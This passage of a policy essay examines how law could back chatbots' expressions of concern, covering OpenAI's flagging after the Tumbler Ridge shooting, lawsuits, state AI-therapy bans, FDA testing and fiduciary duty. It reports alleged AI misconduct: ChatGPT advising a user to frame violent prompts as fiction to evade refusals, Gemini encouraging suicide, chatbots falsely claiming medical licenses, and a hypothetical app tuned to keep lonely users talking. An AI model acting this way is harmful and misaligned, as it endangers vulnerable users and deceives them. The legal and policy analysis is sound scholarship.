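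| Account ban | The user has seriously broken the rules, for example by planning violence | Nobody new |
| Police referral | Reviewers see an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | The police |

On this description, the words "I'm worried about you" don't trigger any action. The software can flag a conversation, or leave it unflagged, whether or not ChatGPT expresses concern in it.

The trusted contact feature ties the words more closely to an action. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* explains that an adult user can nominate another adult, who has a week to accept. If the software detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Reviewers then decide whether to send the contact a short message. OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an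 hour, according to IT Brief New Zealand. A user who is told that the contact may be notified therefore has some reason to expect it. But the feature protects only people who set it up beforehand, and some of the loneliest users will have nobody to nominate.

An adult who has no trusted contact and talks about suicide gets crisis resources and may get a reviewer's attention. OpenAI mentions calling the police only for cases where other people are in danger. A counselor whose suicidal client refused to go to a hospital would often have to call someone.

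### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, over conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees knew of the account and some wanted to tell the police, according to *The Tumbler Ridge Tragedy Reveals Canada’s AI Regulation Failure* (Bélisle-Pipon, 2026). OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified the "credible and imminent planning" its threshold required (O’Leary, 2026).

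Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users failed to detect. On February 10, 2026, when she was 18, she killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI discovered the second account after her name became public.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because people planning violence may not tell a chatbot their target, means or timing. Under the new criteria, the company would have referred the first account to the police. OpenAI had set both the old and the new criteria itself. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company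 had not alerted the police.

A report might not have prevented the shooting. The police already knew Van Rootselaar, as Diab notes in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* Officers had made several mental health calls to her home, and hospitals had admitted her involuntarily more than once. The police had also seized guns from the household, and their lawful owner had petitioned to get them back. Diab takes this as evidence that the professionals around her knew far more about the risk than OpenAI did.

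The same facts can also support reporting. The police knew about the guns and the hospital stays, and OpenAI knew what she had been writing, so a referral would have given the police both pieces of information.

Survivors and bereaved families have sued OpenAI and Altman, and Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports 37 claims. British Columbia sued in September 2026. It wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

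EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* describes one family's complaint, which alleges that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the Canadian police and that the company twice rejected the recommendation. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to present violent prompts as fiction, and that it last messaged her on the day of the shooting, in a conversation titled "School Shooting Timing".

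OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) quotes the company's denial that it has the same "special duty to warn as a psychotherapist". OpenAI says that ChatGPT refused more than 1,800 of her prompts and recommended professional help more than 500 times. It also says that neither the school nor any of the plaintiffs came up in more than 10,000 messages, and that Altman took no part in the decision about the police. The judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, has ordered the release of most of the conversations but has not ruled on whether OpenAI had a duty. She is due to hear the motion on February 11, 2027.

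The 500 recommendations were displays of concern with very little behind them, since each one left the next step to Van Rootselaar.

OpenAI's argument about therapists may be sound against the claim that it should have told the police. For that claim, the plaintiffs need to show a special relationship like the one in *Tarasoff*. Even then, California's requirement of an identifiable victim could defeat them, which is presumably why OpenAI stresses that the messages didn't mention the school. The allegation that ChatGPT helped her may not require a special relationship, because anyone whose own conduct makes an attack more likely can owe the victims ordinary care. The plaintiffs may therefore do better with that allegation than with the claim about OpenAI's silence.

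### Flags that led to nothing

Jonathan Gavalas, of Jupiter, Florida, killed himself on October 2, 2025. In Gavalas v. Google, filed in March 2026, his father alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini drew him into a romantic relationship and encouraged him to die so that they could be together. Lior highlights the allegation that Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content. Google allegedly never restricted the account, even after Gavalas sent Gemini pictures of knives and a video in which he cried and said he loved the chatbot. Google has yet to present most of its defense, and no court has found these allegations true.

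A person who reviews a flag can also make the wrong decision. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) describes Doe v. OpenAI, in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT fed her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her and encouraged him to send her death threats. According to her complaint, OpenAI's software flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025 and shut it down, but a human reviewer restored it the next day, although the conversations named people he was targeting. She says she then reported him to OpenAI, which did nothing.

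OpenAI says it suspended the account on April 8, 2026, when it first learned of the situation. She sued the next day, and on April 13 a San Francisco judge temporarily ordered the company to keep the account locked. Courts can act quickly when a particular person knows she is in danger and has a lawyer, but nobody in Tumbler Ridge knew there was a reason to go to court.

### Lior's case for a duty to protect

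Lior argues that courts should consider extending the therapist's duty to protect to AI companies. The law may require people to act if they know of a serious threat and can do something about it, and AI companies already run systems that give them such knowledge. Warning someone should also be easier for a company than for a therapist, who has to break a strict duty of confidentiality, because American AI companies promise their users much less. Digital privacy law is usually criticized for being weak, but Lior thinks this weakness helps her case.

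A duty to protect would also let courts decide a case by asking what the company knew and whether it responded reasonably, without settling whether a chatbot is a defective product. Lior would consider extending the duty to cover suicide, with companies restricting the account or alerting the authorities, a relative or an emergency contact the user had named.

*AI is already helping people plan mass shootings* (Lior, 2026) proposes a narrower duty. It would arise only when software has flagged a user and people have reviewed the flag, and it could begin with the most serious and credible threats. This duty would cover Tumbler Ridge, but it might not cover Gavalas if all 38 flags were automatic and nobody at Google read them.

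The argument's weak step is inferring a duty to act from knowledge of a danger. Someone who overhears a stranger's threat on a bus usually has no legal duty to tell anyone. The duty in *Tarasoff* depended on the therapist's relationship with the patient, which is much closer than a user's relationship with OpenAI.

Another legal rule might fill the gap. People who undertake to help someone, and lead that person to rely on them, can have a duty to help with reasonable care. A provider that tells a user it may contact a friend has arguably undertaken to help. A chatbot that says "I want to make sure you're safe" has perhaps begun to do the same, though a court could just as easily treat the words as conversation. But this rule would expose the companies that offer the most help to the most liability.

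### How many flags would be right

Lior concedes that even trained therapists find it hard to predict violence and that a duty to protect would produce many false alarms.

Suppose a service has 100 million users, and in a given year 1 in 100,000 of them is planning violence. That makes 1,000 people. The service's detector catches 99% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 990 people who are planning violence and 99,999 who are not:

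990 / (990 + 99,999) ≈ 1%

So about 1% of the flags are correct, even though the detector rarely makes a mistake about any one person. There are so many harmless users that a tiny error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones.

If the company automatically reported every flag, the police would hear about roughly 100 harmless people for each dangerous one. Automatic reporting would be worthwhile only if a correct report did more than 100 times as much good as a false one did harm. That ratio is conceivable when lives are at stake, but the police couldn't investigate 100,000 people properly, so most of the correct reports might do no good.

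Human review raises the share of reports that are correct. Suppose reviewers pass on 90% of the correct flags and 2% of the false ones. The police then get 891 correct reports and about 2,000 false ones, so 31% are correct. But reviewers also dismiss flags on 99 people who were planning violence, a mistake OpenAI's reviewers may have made in 2025. At 15 minutes a flag, the work would take about 25,000 hours a year, or 14 full-time staff, which a large company can easily afford.

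Reviewers may not be that accurate, because they read the same words as the software, and a novelist's convincing murder scene may fool both. The figure of 31% also assumes a detector better than any that companies are known to have. Still, the court in *Tarasoff* did not think that unreliable predictions ruled out a duty.

A flag needs to be more accurate when the response to it could do more harm. Showing a crisis line to 100 people who don't need it does them very little harm, so software can do that on its own. An unexpected visit from armed officers can do real harm, so a person should review the flag before anyone calls the police.

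The difficulty with violence is finding the few real cases, but signs of suicide risk are much more common, so the difficulty there is finding enough people to respond. OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a week. At that rate, the same detector would flag 148,500 users correctly and 99,850 wrongly, so about 60% of its flags would be correct. Reviewing all of them at 15 minutes each would take more than 1,500 full-time staff, for a service an eighth of ChatGPT's size at the time of the estimate.

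### Context, surveillance and the incentive not to look

Diab opposes a legal duty for AI companies to report threats. Canadian law already requires doctors to report suspected child abuse and banks to report suspicious transactions, but Diab thinks AI companies are in a worse position to judge. They see fragments of conversation, often from people who are writing crime novels, playing games or venting, and they seldom know the user's psychiatric history or access to weapons. A company that could be punished for missing a threat, but not for a false report, would report too much to the police, just as doctors practising defensive medicine make unnecessary referrals.

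That objection is stronger against a rule that companies must report every threat than against Lior's proposal. Negligence law requires reasonable care, so a company that reviewed a case competently but decided wrongly would not be liable, just as a therapist who does the same isn't.

Another way to limit over-reporting is to send flagged cases to someone other than the police. Bélisle-Pipon proposes an independent body of trained threat assessors, with binding thresholds for referral and clearer privacy law. Canada's privacy statute already permits disclosure in an emergency that threatens someone's life, but he argues that it was drafted for clear-cut crises and that uncertainty encourages a foreign company to do nothing. Diab accepts that such a body could reduce over-reporting. But he objects that it would still depend on companies scanning millions of private conversations, and that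 people who fear a police report may stop talking about difficult feelings.

Lior shares the worry about surveillance and would limit the duty to conversations that software flags, so companies could keep the rest closed to their staff. The software would still have to scan everything, though. If a government required the scanning, American courts might treat it as a government search, which the Fourth Amendment restricts.

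If a company has a duty to act only on dangers it knows about, it could avoid the duty by not looking for them. Lior replies that courts would probably reject such willful blindness as an excuse now that the danger is well known.

A legal duty to report what a company knows about doesn't always stop it from looking. American law requires online providers to report child sexual abuse material when they know of it but doesn't require them to search for it. OpenAI searches anyway, and its *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the national clearinghouse in the first half of 2026. This is only a partial test of what companies would do about threats, because software can match known images almost exactly and no company wants to be found hosting them. Threats are harder to recognize, and a company that looked and misjudged one could face a lawsuit like those over Tumbler Ridge.

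### What lawmakers have proposed

In June 2026 the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, which would create a Digital Safety Commission and regulate chatbots as well as social media. Under the text from the Parliament of Canada, a chatbot would have to act when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to harm themselves or to seriously injure or kill someone. It would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a suitable crisis service where a person is available at that moment. California's companion chatbot law also requires a referral, but it doesn't require that a person be available to answer.

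The bill's chatbot provisions do not require anyone to notify the police. A provider would have to tell the commission what criteria it uses, "if any", to decide whether to notify the police, and how often it has done so. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, had recommended a similar approach after the shooting. The bill also lets the government add measures for these emergencies by regulation, so a reporting duty might come later without a new statute.

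The penalties are large enough to matter to a big company. Sookman (2026), in *Canada's Bill C-34*, says they are the greater of $10 million and 3% of global revenue, which would be $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. A provider that never set up the interruption would risk losing far more than under California's law, where damages start at $1,000 per violation.

British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* objects that the bill doesn't define a suitable crisis service, which could be the police. Interrupting someone in despair could also feel like the abandonment that psychologists criticized in the Brown University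 study, unless the chatbot kindly explains why it is stopping. Parliament had not passed the bill by October 19, when the justice minister tabled a statement on its effects on rights, published as Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026).

The European Union already has a broader reporting duty. Its Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly when they learn of information suggesting that someone has committed, or is likely to commit, a crime that threatens a person's life or safety. Lawmakers wrote it with websites and social networks in mind, and it is unclear how far it covers private conversations with a chatbot. In the United States, no statute in force appears to require an AI company to warn the police or a potential victim about a violent user, so the question is left to the courts hearing cases like those over Tumbler Ridge.

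## Licensing and human supervision for AI care

A company's duty to act on danger applies only once a user has written something alarming. Licensing applies earlier because it controls who may offer care. Governments can extend it to AI by forbidding chatbots from claiming to be licensed, by reserving therapy for licensed people, or by testing AI systems much as they test clinicians.

### Chatbots that claim a license

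The Pennsylvania lawsuit that prompted Rifai's essay began when a state investigator opened a free Character.AI account and searched for "psychiatry". He chose a character called Emilie, which the site described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient", and wrote that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The character mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), the character also claimed to have a medical degree from Imperial College London, seven years of practice and a Pennsylvania license, and gave an invalid license number. Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April 2026.

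Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character Technologies on May 1 under the state's Medical Practice Act, which forbids practicing medicine or offering to practice it without a license. The board wants an injunction ordering the company to stop. It doesn't have to show that Emilie injured anyone, so it can act before a user is harmed. No court appears to have ruled on the request yet.

California wrote a new rule for the same problem. Under AB 489, in force since January 2026, neither an AI system's advertising nor the way it functions may imply that a licensed health professional is providing its care or advice, according to a California Assembly analysis. Using a protected title such as "doctor" is only one way to break the rule. Tennessee's law is narrower. It bars developers and deployers from advertising or representing that an AI system can act as a qualified mental health professional,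 but it also lets private parties sue, as LexBlog (2026) notes. Nebraska has a similar ban, according to Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health*.

A false license number misleads people about what backs an expression of concern. A user who believes the number is real can reasonably infer that a licensing board would punish Emilie for neglecting him, when in fact no board could. Laws against such claims correct the user's mistake, but they don't give him anyone with a duty to act.

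In The Hastings Center's *The Limits of Unauthorized Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI*, Roee Amir, Vardit Ravitsky and Glenn Cohen argue that suits like Pennsylvania's will miss most of the problem. Medical practice acts forbid both claiming to be a doctor and doing a doctor's work. Pennsylvania's suit relies on what Emilie claimed and doesn't allege that any of its replies were clinically wrong. Companies can easily train their chatbots not to make such claims, and many already publish disclaimers. Regulators would then have to prove that a chatbot was doing a doctor's work, which means deciding when a conversation becomes the practice of medicine.

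That is especially hard in mental health, where clinicians find out what is wrong by talking with patients, and talking is also much of the treatment. With a human therapist, an appointment, a fee or a clinic shows that treatment is taking place. A chatbot is available all the time, usually for a flat fee or none, and people in despair turn to it on the same screen they use for homework and games.

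Companies haven't yet removed all the false claims. White (2026) reports in *Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose as Doctors* that a month after the suit, chatbots on five websites told journalists they held Pennsylvania medical licenses. But the journalists had prompted them, and a month is a short time to fix this. The main argument holds even if the false claims persist, because a character described as "Emilie, a good listener" could have the same conversation about depression without claiming a license.

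### State laws that reserve therapy for people

Several states have gone further and restricted AI care itself. The table compares six of them with Utah, which allows mental health chatbots under certain conditions.

| State | What companies may not do | What AI may do under a clinician | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois (2025) | Offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it | Paperwork, records and data analysis, but no therapeutic conversation | Licensing department can fine up to $10,000 per violation |
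| Nevada (2025) | Offer AI specifically programmed to give mental health care, or claim that AI can give it | Administrative tasks | State agency can sue for up to $15,000 per violation |
| Maine (2026) | Offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it | Administrative and supplementary support | Unfair-trade law; board discipline for clinicians |
| Vermont (2026) | Offer mental health services through AI unless a professional provides them | Services that the professional reviews and approves | Attorney general and private parties can sue; board discipline for clinicians |
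| Rhode Island (2026) | Offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it | Therapeutic conversation with the clinician's own consenting patients | State can investigate, but the act sets no fine for AI therapy itself |
| Colorado (2026) | Claim or imply that AI provides psychotherapy | Therapeutic conversation while the clinician takes part | Consumer protection law; board discipline for clinicians |
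| Utah (2025) | Hide that a mental health chatbot is AI, or sell users' health information | No clinician has to take part in conversations | State agency can fine up to $2,500 per violation |

Published counts of these laws differ because they group different kinds of rules together. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists the six states above Utah in the table, plus Tennessee. *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* (MultiState, 2026) counted five states with therapy chatbot laws, including Idaho and Utah, in April, before four of those on Ruder's list had acted or their laws had been widely noticed.

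The statutes support a smaller number of bans. Tennessee only prohibits making a certain claim. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) regulates how therapists use AI and forbids anyone to present AI as psychotherapy or suggest that users' data is as confidential as it would be with a therapist. It has no general ban on companies offering AI therapy under another name. That leaves five states that prohibit companies from offering therapy by AI alone. Rhode Island's ban may not apply yet. Under its own text, the act takes effect on passage, but Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) gives the effective date as January 2027.

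California came close to joining them. Its legislature passed SB 903, which would have banned companion chatbots from providing therapy, with votes of 40 to 0 in the Senate and 74 to 1 in the Assembly. Senator Padilla's office described the bill's principle as being that AI could be a professional's tool but "cannot be the professional itself". The governor vetoed the bill on September 30, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026).

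Some of these laws explicitly regulate expressions of concern. Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars AI from "offering emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to a therapist's clients in distress. Colorado, Rhode Island and Vermont also list empathy in their definitions of therapeutic communication. But the Illinois definition covers only interactions in a clinical or professional setting, so ChatGPT can probably tell people at home "I'm worried about you" even if they are clients of a Chicago counseling practice that can't let its software say so.

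The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) leaves a similar gap, since it bans only systems "specifically programmed" to provide what would count as professional care if a human provided it. A commercial version of Therabot would be illegal there, but a general-purpose chatbot used for the same purpose probably would not. Defenders of the law can answer that a product built for therapy invites more reliance, but banning only that product may send people in distress to a system that no clinician helped to design.

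The size of the penalties depends on what counts as one violation, which the Illinois and Nevada acts don't define. For a character like Emilie with 45,500 interactions, the maximum in Nevada would be $15,000 if a court counted the character once, or about $683 million if it counted each interaction. In both states the money goes to the government, so an injured user who wants compensation has to bring an ordinary damages suit. By contrast, the Vermont General Assembly's *H.816* (2026) gives private parties the same remedies as other victims of unfair business practices, but its list of professionals who may provide care includes some psychotherapists without a license.

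Utah allows mental health chatbots but tries to make them safer. Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* requires a mental health chatbot to disclose that it is AI before a user can start, when a user returns after seven days away, and whenever a user asks. Suppliers may not use what people write to the chatbot to choose which other companies' products to advertise to them.

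Utah Code's *Mental health chatbots* also gives suppliers a defense against a charge of breaking the professional licensing law if they can show that they followed a written safety policy and kept the required records. Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* says the policy must describe how licensed mental health professionals are involved. This gives companies a reason to consult clinicians, but it doesn't make any clinician responsible for a particular user.

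### One clinician and thousands of conversations

Where a law lets AI talk to patients under supervision, the supervising clinician is the natural guarantor. She has a license to lose, and she can call a patient or send for help. How much she is responsible for varies by state.

Illinois gives the licensed professional "full responsibility" for everything the AI system produces. This is reasonable there because the system can only help with tasks such as records and scheduling, and the professional can check its work before it affects a client.

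Rhode Island allows AI systems to hold therapeutic conversations but divides the responsibility for them. Under the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026), the clinician answers for her own judgment and for "reasonable therapeutic oversight", but not for the "outputs" of a system that a vendor controls. If the system gives a suicidal patient a harmful reply overnight, the clinician can say that the reply was the vendor's output, and the vendor can say that she should have been overseeing it. The patient's family may have a good claim against one of them, but would have to find out which. The act does give the clinician a clear duty when a patient mentions that he uses an AI program on his own initiative. She must then monitor his safety and intervene when necessary.

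Colorado's rule leaves less room for dispute about supervision. AI may take part in therapeutic communication only while the clinician and the client are interacting in real time, and reading the transcript afterwards isn't enough. So when the software expresses sympathy, someone with a duty to the client is present. The clinician isn't liable for defects that are the developer's fault, but she is there to notice them. But the rule limits the client's help to the hours the therapist can work, and part of a chatbot's appeal is that it answers at night.

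Vermont's act requires the professional to review and approve "any mental health services" that AI helps to provide. It doesn't specify whether that means approving every reply or approving the system once.

That difference matters a great deal when a clinician has thousands of users. In the Therabot trial, staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns among 106 users, which gives some idea of the workload. If all 15 interventions fell within the four weeks of access, a supervisor with 5,000 similar users would have about 700 in four weeks, or 35 every working day. At half an hour each, they would take more than 17 hours a day. The trial recruited people with symptoms or at high risk, so a broader group would need less help. At a tenth of the rate, the supervisor would have three or four interventions a day, a manageable number if she knew which conversations needed them.

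If each user has one conversation a day and she takes five minutes to read one, she can read 96 in eight hours, or about 2% of the total, so she depends on software to pick out the dangerous ones. If the software misses one in five of those, she will almost never see the ones it missed, and the threat of losing her license can't change that. Of the earlier conditions for adequate backing, she has a duty and a penalty that matters to her, but she lacks the ability to act for those users.

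Human organizations also put one person in charge of many others. A hospital's head of nursing may be responsible for hundreds of nurses and directly observe few of them. But each nurse has a license and a personal duty to call for help, so the head of nursing is an additional safeguard. An AI system has no duties of its own, so its supervisor may be the only safeguard.

Naming a supervisor can make things worse if it lets the company escape blame. In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when automated systems fail, responsibility tends to fall on a nearby human who had little control over them. She compared this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the impact of a crash, except that the person protects the technology instead of the people using it. A clinician who signs off on an AI's care of 5,000 users for a monthly fee would be in that position.

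I think a supervisor can be a real guarantor only for conversations that reach her in time for her to act. Rules could increase the number of such conversations by limiting how many users she supervises and letting her interrupt a conversation or shut the system down. The provider would have to answer for dangerous conversations that its software never showed her, since it chose the software and decided how many supervisors to hire.

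### The FDA's proposed test of competence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. On August 18, 2026, it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. The paper outlines an assessment of competence inspired by how physicians train and qualify, with requirements that would scale with risk.

Two scales would determine the risk. The first is what the system does, which ranges from only giving information, to directing someone's actions, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting autonomously. The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong answer. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the first scale corresponds to the probability of harm, because mistakes are more likely to cause harm when fewer people check them, and the second corresponds to its severity.

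A system that explains what a panic attack is would be low on both scales. One that tells a user whether to go to the emergency room after an overdose directs an action, and a wrong answer could be fatal. A system that decided on its own whether to alert a crisis team would be at the top of both scales. The warmth of a system's replies doesn't directly change its position on either scale, although a user may be readier to act on advice that sounds caring.

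The assessment would have two parts. *Benchmarking* would run the device through a standard set of test cases to check its clinical knowledge, its reasoning, its safety behavior and how well these carry over to new situations. *Clinical confirmation* would then look for problems that appear only with real patients or in real workplaces. The possible methods include the following:

- testing the device on past patients' messages
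- running it alongside normal care without letting it affect that care
- having people play patients, as Leslie Jamison did for medical students
- asking clinicians to judge its answers
- following new patients in a study

After release, the maker might repeat the benchmarks regularly, have clinicians review samples of conversations and watch for declining performance. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. She also objects that the paper doesn't explain how makers should set the standards a device must meet, which arguably should come before discussing how to test it.

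The paper is a nonbinding request for comment, not draft or final guidance. It lists 26 questions, with responses due by October 19, 2026. It doesn't address whether the FDA already has the legal authority to carry out the paper's ideas, and Lenz thinks the ones on monitoring after release may require new powers.

Such a test would also miss many chatbots that people confide in. Whether software is a medical device depends largely on its maker's intended use, so a company that sells a companion or a general assistant can usually avoid review. Amir and colleagues found the same weakness in laws about professional titles.

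For companies that want to offer treatment, FDA clearance could work somewhat like a license in some states. Rhode Island exempts AI tools that the FDA has reviewed and cleared. Vermont lets professionals prescribe or recommend products that the FDA has authorized. The Illinois and Nevada acts contain no such exception, so even an FDA-cleared system could not treat anyone there by itself.

### What a license for software would lack

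Losing a license may end a counselor's career, but software has no career, so the threat has to deter the company that sells it. That threat can be strong, because a company that earns most of its money from one chatbot would fear losing permission to offer it.

Regulators may be slow to suspend an AI system's license. Suspending one counselor leaves a few dozen clients to find someone else, but suspending a popular chatbot would cut off perhaps millions of people at once, including some in crisis. The distress of Replika's users in 2023 suggests how users might react. The more people depend on a system, the harder it becomes to withdraw its license, so the company is less likely to be penalized just when a failure would do the most harm. Smaller penalties, such as barring new users until the company fixes a fault, would be easier to impose.

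It matters less that an AI system has no career to lose if human licensing works mainly through selection and training, as the evidence on midwives suggests. Software can also be examined, and for much longer than any human candidate would tolerate.

A board learns less from examining software than from examining a person, though. When a human candidate recognizes suicidal intent in ten practice interviews, examiners can assume she will also recognize it in slang or a joke, because people who can do one can usually do the other. They have less reason to assume this of a language model, which may handle a hard case well and then fail on an easy one with unusual wording. Human candidates have also worked under supervision for months or years, and their teachers have seen how they behave when they don't think anyone is grading them.

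Updates also make chatbots difficult to license. A counselor changes little in the month after she passes her examinations, but a provider can change a chatbot for every user overnight, as OpenAI did with the overly flattering version of GPT-4o. Any license would therefore have to apply to a particular version. If testing took two months and the company released an update every month, regulators would always be approving a version that users no longer had.

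One solution is to freeze the approved version, but users would then wait longer for improvements, including safety improvements. Another is for the maker to submit a plan in advance that lists the changes it will make and how it will test each one. Lenz suggests that such plans could help, but points out that a generative system's performance can drift even when nobody has deliberately changed the design. Current rules require new testing when the design changes, so this drift might not trigger it.

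Many health apps also run on a model that another company built and can change. The app's maker could hold the license without controlling the part of the product that writes "I'm worried about you". The FDA paper raises the possibility of letting model developers file information about their models with the agency for device makers to refer to. Regulators would then know more about the model, but the filing wouldn't by itself oblige the developer to warn the app's maker before changing it.

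When a company finds that its chatbot never asks about suicide, it can correct the fault in every conversation, which is an advantage over human counselors, whom a board must correct one at a time. But until someone finds the fault, it also affects every conversation, so a license for software would need to work more like drug approval, with continuing surveillance and the power to order a recall, than like a counselor's license.

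## Fiduciary duty, insurance and tested behavior as backing for AI

A license could show that a chatbot recognizes suicidal messages, but it wouldn't stop the provider from profiting when a lonely person keeps talking. Suppose a companion app earns four cents in advertising for each hour of conversation, and a user mentions that an old friend has invited him to dinner. The provider has tested two versions of its model, one that would encourage him to go and one that would tell him how much it will miss him. Users average 60 minutes a day with the first version and 75 with the second. Across 10 million users, the extra 15 minutes bring in $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year.

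Fiduciary duty applies to this conflict because it includes a rule against conflicts of interest. Negligence law hardly applies, since a user who skips a dinner has no injury that a court would compensate.

### Information fiduciaries and their critics

The legal scholar Jack Balkin made the best-known proposal for such a duty online in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). He defines an information fiduciary as someone whose relationship with another person creates special duties about the information gained through it. Doctors and lawyers, for example, learn people's secrets and may not use them against those people. Balkin argued that online companies should have similar but lighter duties. In *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020), he based these duties on people's dependence on companies that use personal data to predict and control people's behavior. The companion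 app fits this description, since the provider knows the user is lonely only because he said so.

Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that many American technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe loyalty to the corporation and its shareholders. A duty of loyalty to users would conflict with that duty whenever users' and shareholders' interests diverged, as they constantly do at a company that sells users' attention. Such a company can't easily remove the conflict by giving up advertising, the way a doctor can sell shares in a drug company. Khan and Pozen also feared that the fiduciary label would make lawmakers complacent about stronger regulation.

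Andrew Tuch defended the proposal in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020). Directors have to pursue profit within the law, so a duty to users would limit them much as a pollution law does. Companies that manage other people's investments already owe loyalty to their clients, while their directors owe it to shareholders.

This answers the legal objection but not the one about incentives. The companion app's directors could lawfully give up the $36.5 million, but they would still have a reason not to. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against other people's interests. This duty gives them more freedom to put users first, but users can't sue to enforce it.

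Courts can make a disloyal fiduciary hand over its profit even if the other person lost nothing, so this remedy suits the case of the missed dinner. But if only one such scheme in four is discovered, the provider expects to lose about $9 million and keeps the clinging version. The penalty would have to exceed $146 million, four times the profit, to make the provider drop it. The actual discovery rate may be lower than one in four, because the evidence is in the provider's internal tests and a single clinging reply looks like affection.

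### Concern as a promise by the provider

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that the display of concern itself creates the fiduciary duty. Fiduciary status requires an *undertaking*, an express or implied commitment to act in someone's interest on which that person reasonably relies. Providers control how a system behaves, and users can't check whether it serves them but come to rely on it over months. These facts alone don't make a provider a fiduciary, since employers also have power over people who depend on them.

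Lange argues that a provider makes a fiduciary undertaking when it designs an assistant to express attentiveness, constancy and concern. Fiduciary law typically treats such undertakings as binding even if the contract disavows them. The undertaking is stronger if the system is meant for companionship or sensitive advice, invites people to disclose a lot, and is designed for prolonged use. A general-purpose assistant that someone has customized and confided in for months would also qualify.

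If courts accepted this, a chatbot's statement "I'm worried about you" would help create the backing it now lacks. But courts might not accept it. Australia's High Court has held that doctors owe patients no general duty of loyalty, even though doctors express concern every day. It would be strange if expressing sympathy placed a stricter duty on a chatbot's provider than on a surgeon.

On Lange's account, the companion app's provider is disloyal as soon as its interest in longer conversations shapes the model, whether or not anyone is harmed. It must eliminate the conflict, neutralize it or stop the activity. It could try to neutralize the conflict by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the model's behavior and letting outsiders review the training. Lange concedes that this is harder than in finance, where an adviser's commission is separate from her advice.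 A commercial chatbot's training may directly optimize the measure of engagement.

Lange would also restrict well-meant changes. If the provider made the app end every conversation after an hour because it thought lonely people should go out more, the provider would be putting its own view of what is good for users ahead of what they signed up for. Lange would have the provider justify the change and consider letting users choose. Changes that the law requires, such as protections for minors, are different, though the provider should still tell users about them.

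In response to Khan and Pozen, Lange limits the account to long-term use of AI assistants, rather than digital platforms in general, and presents it as an addition to regulation. The account is more about how companies organize themselves than what an individual could win in court. It therefore describes a duty in detail but leaves it to others to provide the penalty for breaching it.

Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, likewise holds that companies take on fiduciary responsibilities when they design a chatbot to seem like a humanlike adviser. Erickson writes that no such duty applies to conversational AI today, so a chatbot can favor an advertiser without the user knowing. Erickson would require providers to put users' interests ahead of engagement and to disclose conflicts of interest, perhaps at the top of a message. Telling the lonely user that the company earns more when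 he stays might not help him much. Lange observes that people forget warnings about flattery or assume that the present conversation is an exception.

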